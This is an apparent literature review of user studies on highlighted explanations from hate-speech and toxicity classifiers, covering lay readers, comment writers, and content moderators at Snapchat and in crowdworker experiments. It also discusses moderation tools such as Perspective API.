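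People act on highlights whether or not the highlights are useful. With LIME, 67 per cent of the words participants replaced first were among the most strongly highlighted fifth, the highest share for any method. Yet in the test, the LIME group lowered BERT's confidence no more than people who had never seen an explanation.

The success of the cue words suggests that people may learn more about an abuse classifier from a list of words that matter across many texts than from the highlights of one tweet. But a list can still be puzzling. In product reviews, "problems" is a sign of a positive review and "fit" of a negative one. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, explain that people mention fit mostly when a product didn't fit.

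Qu and colleagues gave 300 people different kinds of help with such words. People could tell whether a word indicated a positive or negative review from a chart of how often it occurred in each, but they did not find the chart helpful or trustworthy. Seeing training reviews that contained the word, or common phrases around it, helped them explain the association. Similarly, a sample of labelled retweets from the training data might help readers work out why "RT" has a high score in DeepHate's figure, which shows them only a dark colour.

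### Writers rewording their comments

Highlights could also help the person who wrote a comment. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes an editor that uses a toxicity classifier's attention to choose which words to underline, suggests replacements for some of them and updates the toxicity score as the writer types. In the experiment, 50 online workers reworded toxic comments, four without the tool and then four with it. Another 1,458 people compared the results.

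The classifier still labelled 9.9 per cent of the comments toxic after people edited them without the tool, but only 2.4 per cent after they edited them with it. Human raters, however, judged comments toxic more often when they had been edited with the tool. Replacing a few underlined words can stop the classifier from labelling a comment toxic without removing the hostility. Edits kept the original meaning about 60 per cent of the time, with or without the tool. People using the tool were less likely to make a comment worse, but also less likely to make a very toxic comment much better.

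Several editors noticed that the classifier reacted more to individual words than to meaning, which is a serious flaw. One found that an affectionate sentence with a swear word scored 100 per cent toxic, while a wish that someone would not wake up tomorrow scored 2 per cent. 80 per cent of the editors said that the tool helped them understand how comments got their labels, but this understanding did not lead them to write kinder comments.

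The experiment can't isolate the effect of the highlights, because the tool combined them with suggestions and a live score. Every participant also used the tool second, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If the results came mainly from the suggestions, better suggestions might help, but writers' preferences make them hard to produce. According to *DeMod* (2024), which describes a similar tool for the Chinese platform Weibo, users want suggestions to preserve their meaning and personal style as far as possible. If a comment is meant as an insult, a reworded version that keeps the meaning may get past a classifier and still hurt the person it targets.

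## Studies of content moderators

The lay readers in the previous section judged how toxic a comment seemed, or guessed what other people would think of it. A content moderator applies a platform's written policy and makes one decision per post, which may differ from the moderator's own opinion. Social media policies also forbid some posts that most definitions of hate speech exclude, such as threats against people who belong to no protected group.

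*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes how moderation work is usually divided. Software removes the posts it flags with high confidence, and trained reviewers judge the rest, including posts that users report. The same reviewers handle appeals, so they also have to recognise when a flag was wrong. They must work quickly because there are so many posts. Experienced moderators know the policy by heart, so a highlight may help them less than it helps an online worker who has just read the instructions.

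### Time saved by labelled spans

Calabrese and colleagues recruited 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. In the first setting, moderators saw only the post. In the second, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw the post with coloured spans, each labelled with its role in the rule. For "immigrants are parasites", the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

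The researchers varied the order of the settings and rotated the blocks of posts between settings, so no moderator saw a post twice and no setting had easier posts than the others. They then estimated how much each explanation changed the time moderators spent per post, allowing for the post's length and the moderator's usual speed.

| | Policy rule | Labelled spans |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
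| Moderators who got significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| No significant change | 52% | 52% |
| Moderators who got significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Used the explanation consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored it | 12% | 8% |

Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post, so the labelled spans saved 7.4 per cent of their time, while the policy rule saved none. Over 800 posts, the spans save about 18 minutes out of four hours.

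The 1.34-second saving has a standard error of 0.32 seconds, so it is unlikely to be due entirely to chance. But the statistical model assumes that the spans help every moderator equally, and they clearly didn't. The standard error therefore probably understates the uncertainty about the saving for a different group of moderators.

All three moderators who got slower with the labelled spans had seen that setting first. Nearly half of the 25 moderators said the posts were unlike the ones they usually review, so they may have needed time to adjust at the start, whichever setting came first. The spans came first for nine moderators and each of the other two settings for eight, so this adjustment would, if anything, slightly reduce the measured time saved with the spans.

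The result is harder to apply to selection shares because people marked the spans, which came from PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 posts. Calabrese and colleagues used human annotations because the best published model for producing such spans had an F1 of only 53 per cent, and they didn't want its frequent mistakes to hide the value of correct explanations. Newer models may do better, but the 1.34 seconds was measured with highlights that were mostly right.

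Selection counts also lack the labels that these moderators saw. A count gives "immigrants" a number but doesn't identify it as the target. No moderator saw the same spans highlighted in a single colour without labels, so highlighting alone might have produced all of the saving or none of it. The policy rule described the kind of violation without pointing to any words, and it didn't help. This suggests that pointing to the words matters, but doesn't show that it would be enough without labels.

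In a survey afterwards, 84 per cent of the moderators preferred the labelled spans, although only 36 per cent worked significantly faster with them. They criticised the mistakes in the spans and said they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context. In their regular work, they are most often unsure because of slang, unknown words or symbols, and missing cultural context, and colouring an unfamiliar word doesn't explain its meaning.

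### Errors and wrong highlights

The moderators decided faster, with no significant change in accuracy. Without explanations, individual moderators were between 73 and 92 per cent accurate. However, 90 per cent of the posts broke the policy, so a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have been 90 per cent accurate. The study also measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, whereas platforms normally treat their moderators' decisions as the standard.

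Calabrese and colleagues planted errors in some explanations to imitate an imperfect model. One post in ten broke the policy but came with a wrong explanation. In one example, the writer calls Muslim countries "full of terrorists", but the false labels identify the writer's trans boyfriend as the target. Another tenth of the posts broke no rule but came with explanations indicating that they did. For these, the researchers invented a span or removed the label showing that the writer rejected the hateful words. The moderators' accuracy didn't change significantly on either kind of post.

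Only the harmless posts test whether moderators trust a wrong highlight too much, because on the others a moderator who believed the false explanation would still have reached the right verdict. Each moderator judged 80 harmless posts per setting. For someone who gets 80 per cent of them right, the standard error of the difference between two settings is about 6 percentage points, so the study could detect only a large change in one person's accuracy. Even across all 25 moderators, it could miss a drop of 2 points.

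The experiment also couldn't show whether moderators would miss more abuse when nothing is highlighted, because every post in the third setting had highlighted spans pointing to a violation. The lay readers tested by Carton and colleagues may have missed more abuse when posts had no highlights.

Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) compared real highlights with random ones in *Hate Explained*. They call their 100 participants moderators, but recruited them through Clickworker, an online labour marketplace. Five senior moderators selected the study's texts from a large collection in which software had marked the writer's intent, such as a threat or derogation, and the groups mentioned.

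| What people saw | Accuracy | Seconds per text | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.67 | 27.0 | |
| Intent | 0.79 | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random version of intent | 0.66 | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Groups | 0.68 | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random version of groups | 0.64 | 39.5 | 2.54 |

Participants took about 5 seconds longer per text with random highlights than with real ones, but their accuracy was only 1 to 3 points lower than with no highlights. They seem to have noticed that the random highlights were useless and spent time working around them. A highlighted slur in a post that quotes the slur to criticise it would be harder to dismiss, because it looks like a good reason to remove the post. The apparent disadvantage of highlights compared with plain text is less informative, since participants who saw highlights also had to rate how helpful they were.

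Intent highlights raised accuracy by 12 points, but participants may have taken the answer from labels such as "threat". If the software applied intent labels mainly to hateful texts, participants could do well by following them without considering the highlighted words. Group highlights, which don't imply a verdict in the same way, raised accuracy by only 1 point. Selection shares don't state an intent either, so their effect may be closer to that 1-point gain.

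### Relying on explicit words

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that hides or softens hateful language to protect moderators' mental health. Only 11 of their 80 participants had ever moderated an online community, such as a Facebook group. All 80 played moderators for a fictional Korean news site and decided whether to delete or keep each of 100 comments, half of them hateful.

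One group of 20 saw the target of each comment highlighted in grey and the offensive expression underlined. A second group saw a grey cover over the target, and a third saw milder paraphrases of the offensive expressions. The last group saw both the cover and the paraphrases but could click to reveal the original words. Harmless comments had similar marks on ordinary key words, so a mark didn't show whether a comment was harmful.

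The table includes the share of harmless comments that people deleted. This share can be calculated from the reported accuracy and recall because half the comments were hateful.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Share of hateful comments deleted (recall) | Share of harmless comments deleted | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted targets, underlined offensive words | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 18.1 |
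| Hidden targets | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 18.1 |
| Paraphrased offensive words | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 26.1 |
| Both changes, with the option to reveal | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 25.2 |

The differences in accuracy and recall were not significant. Park and colleagues point to the higher recall in the last two groups, but these groups also deleted more harmless comments, so they may just have been more willing to delete. Individuals varied so much that a study with groups of 20 could easily have missed a real difference. In the first group, one person deleted 5 per cent of the hateful comments and another deleted 98 per cent.

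The first group missed 38 per cent of the hateful comments even though the offensive words were underlined. We can't tell whether the underlining helped or hurt, because no group saw plain comments. The interviews are a reason for concern, though. Many participants who could see the original words said they looked for explicit expressions, and one described focusing on the underlined words. People who saw paraphrases more often described judging the comment as a whole, but they took about 44 per cent longer.

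Seeing the insults could have encouraged this shortcut even without underlining. But highlights that favour insults would probably encourage it more, and moderators who use it could miss hateful comments that contain no insulting word.

Hiding and paraphrasing didn't significantly improve mood or reduce fatigue, but participants rated the altered hateful comments as less severe, about 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.9 for the originals. If a policy depends on severity, softer wording could therefore affect moderation decisions.

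### Discomfort and workload

Highlights may also affect how moderators feel about the work. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied this in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (2023). They recruited 283 online workers, roughly half of them Asian, to act as moderators. Participants judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate related to COVID-19. The classifier was right about six. Many of the tweets were borderline because the researchers chose those about which the classifier was least confident.

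One group of participants saw no explanation, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw a version of each tweet edited slightly so that the classifier would no longer flag it. Before and after the task, everyone rated six negative feelings on a five-point scale. The total of these ratings rose by an average of 3.4 points without an explanation and 1.7 points with highlights.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that highlights let people look at a few hateful words without working out the meaning of the whole sentence. If that explains the relief, moderators may also miss a quotation or a joke because they read less of the sentence. The study didn't record what people read. The evidence for the relief is fairly weak. Its p-value was 0.033, and the study compared three conditions on five measures, then looked for differences between Asian and non-Asian participants. With so many comparisons,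 one p-value this low could easily be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues report that people were more accurate with highlights than with edited tweets, but not significantly more accurate than with no explanation. Both kinds of explanation made people take longer. Perceived workload differed significantly between Asian and non-Asian participants only when there was no explanation. This doesn't establish that explanations reduce the gap, because the gap with explanations could fall short of significance without being reliably smaller than the gap without them.

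The edited tweets had clearer drawbacks. Discomfort rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants who saw them and by 1.7 points among non-Asian participants. People who saw edited tweets also became more likely to agree with stereotyped statements than people who saw no explanation. Some edits removed only the part that had triggered the classifier and left an insult in place, so the tool in effect presented a hateful tweet as acceptable. We can learn little from these effects about a moderator who reads such posts for a full shift.

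### What moderation tools display

Park and colleagues describe highlighted targets and underlined offensive words as standard visual support in moderation tools, citing Discord as one example. They say word filters are common on platforms such as Twitch and Facebook. If a filter flags a message because it contains a listed word, highlighting that word explains the flag exactly, but a classifier that uses the whole message has no single trigger to highlight.

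According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective, a public toxicity scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit, has been the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Google's documentation describes an overall score for a comment and scores for spans within it, which the service returns only if the model can score parts of a comment. A span's toxicity score may differ from how much the span added to the overall score.

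Software that uses Perspective does not have to keep the span scores. Coral Project's *CommentRevisionPerspectiveMetadata*, which documents part of a commenting system, lists only one number to compare with a threshold, the toxicity score.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion thread about the forum software Discourse, one participant says that customers now use an AI triage feature that can be adapted to each community. Others discuss using general language models instead. A prompted language model can also write a reason for its answer.

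*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes the main aim of explanations as helping moderators decide faster, more accurately and more consistently. It also describes a system that picks out the relevant policy clauses for human review. The Snapchat results suggest that experienced moderators may gain little time from such a system, since the policy rule alone saved them none. New moderators, or volunteers who moderate several communities with different rules, might gain more.

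*MoMoE* (2025) proposes written justifications to support human moderators. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that moderators need access to the reasons behind a model's decisions, and it examines a toxicity classifier with SHAP and integrated gradients. Such an analysis can help developers find errors, but only an experiment with moderators can show whether the explanations improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations on online workers rather than moderators, and Švec and colleagues compared their highlights with words the researchers had marked themselves.

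No published study appears to have shown moderators highlights based on selection counts. The Snapchat design could be extended to test them by adding two settings. One would show the human-made spans in a single colour, to test whether moderators need the labels. The other would colour words by selection share, to test whether this saves time. The test should include many more harmless posts, as well as abusive posts in which the strongest colours fall on the wrong words, so that the researchers could measure both wrongful removals and missed abuse.
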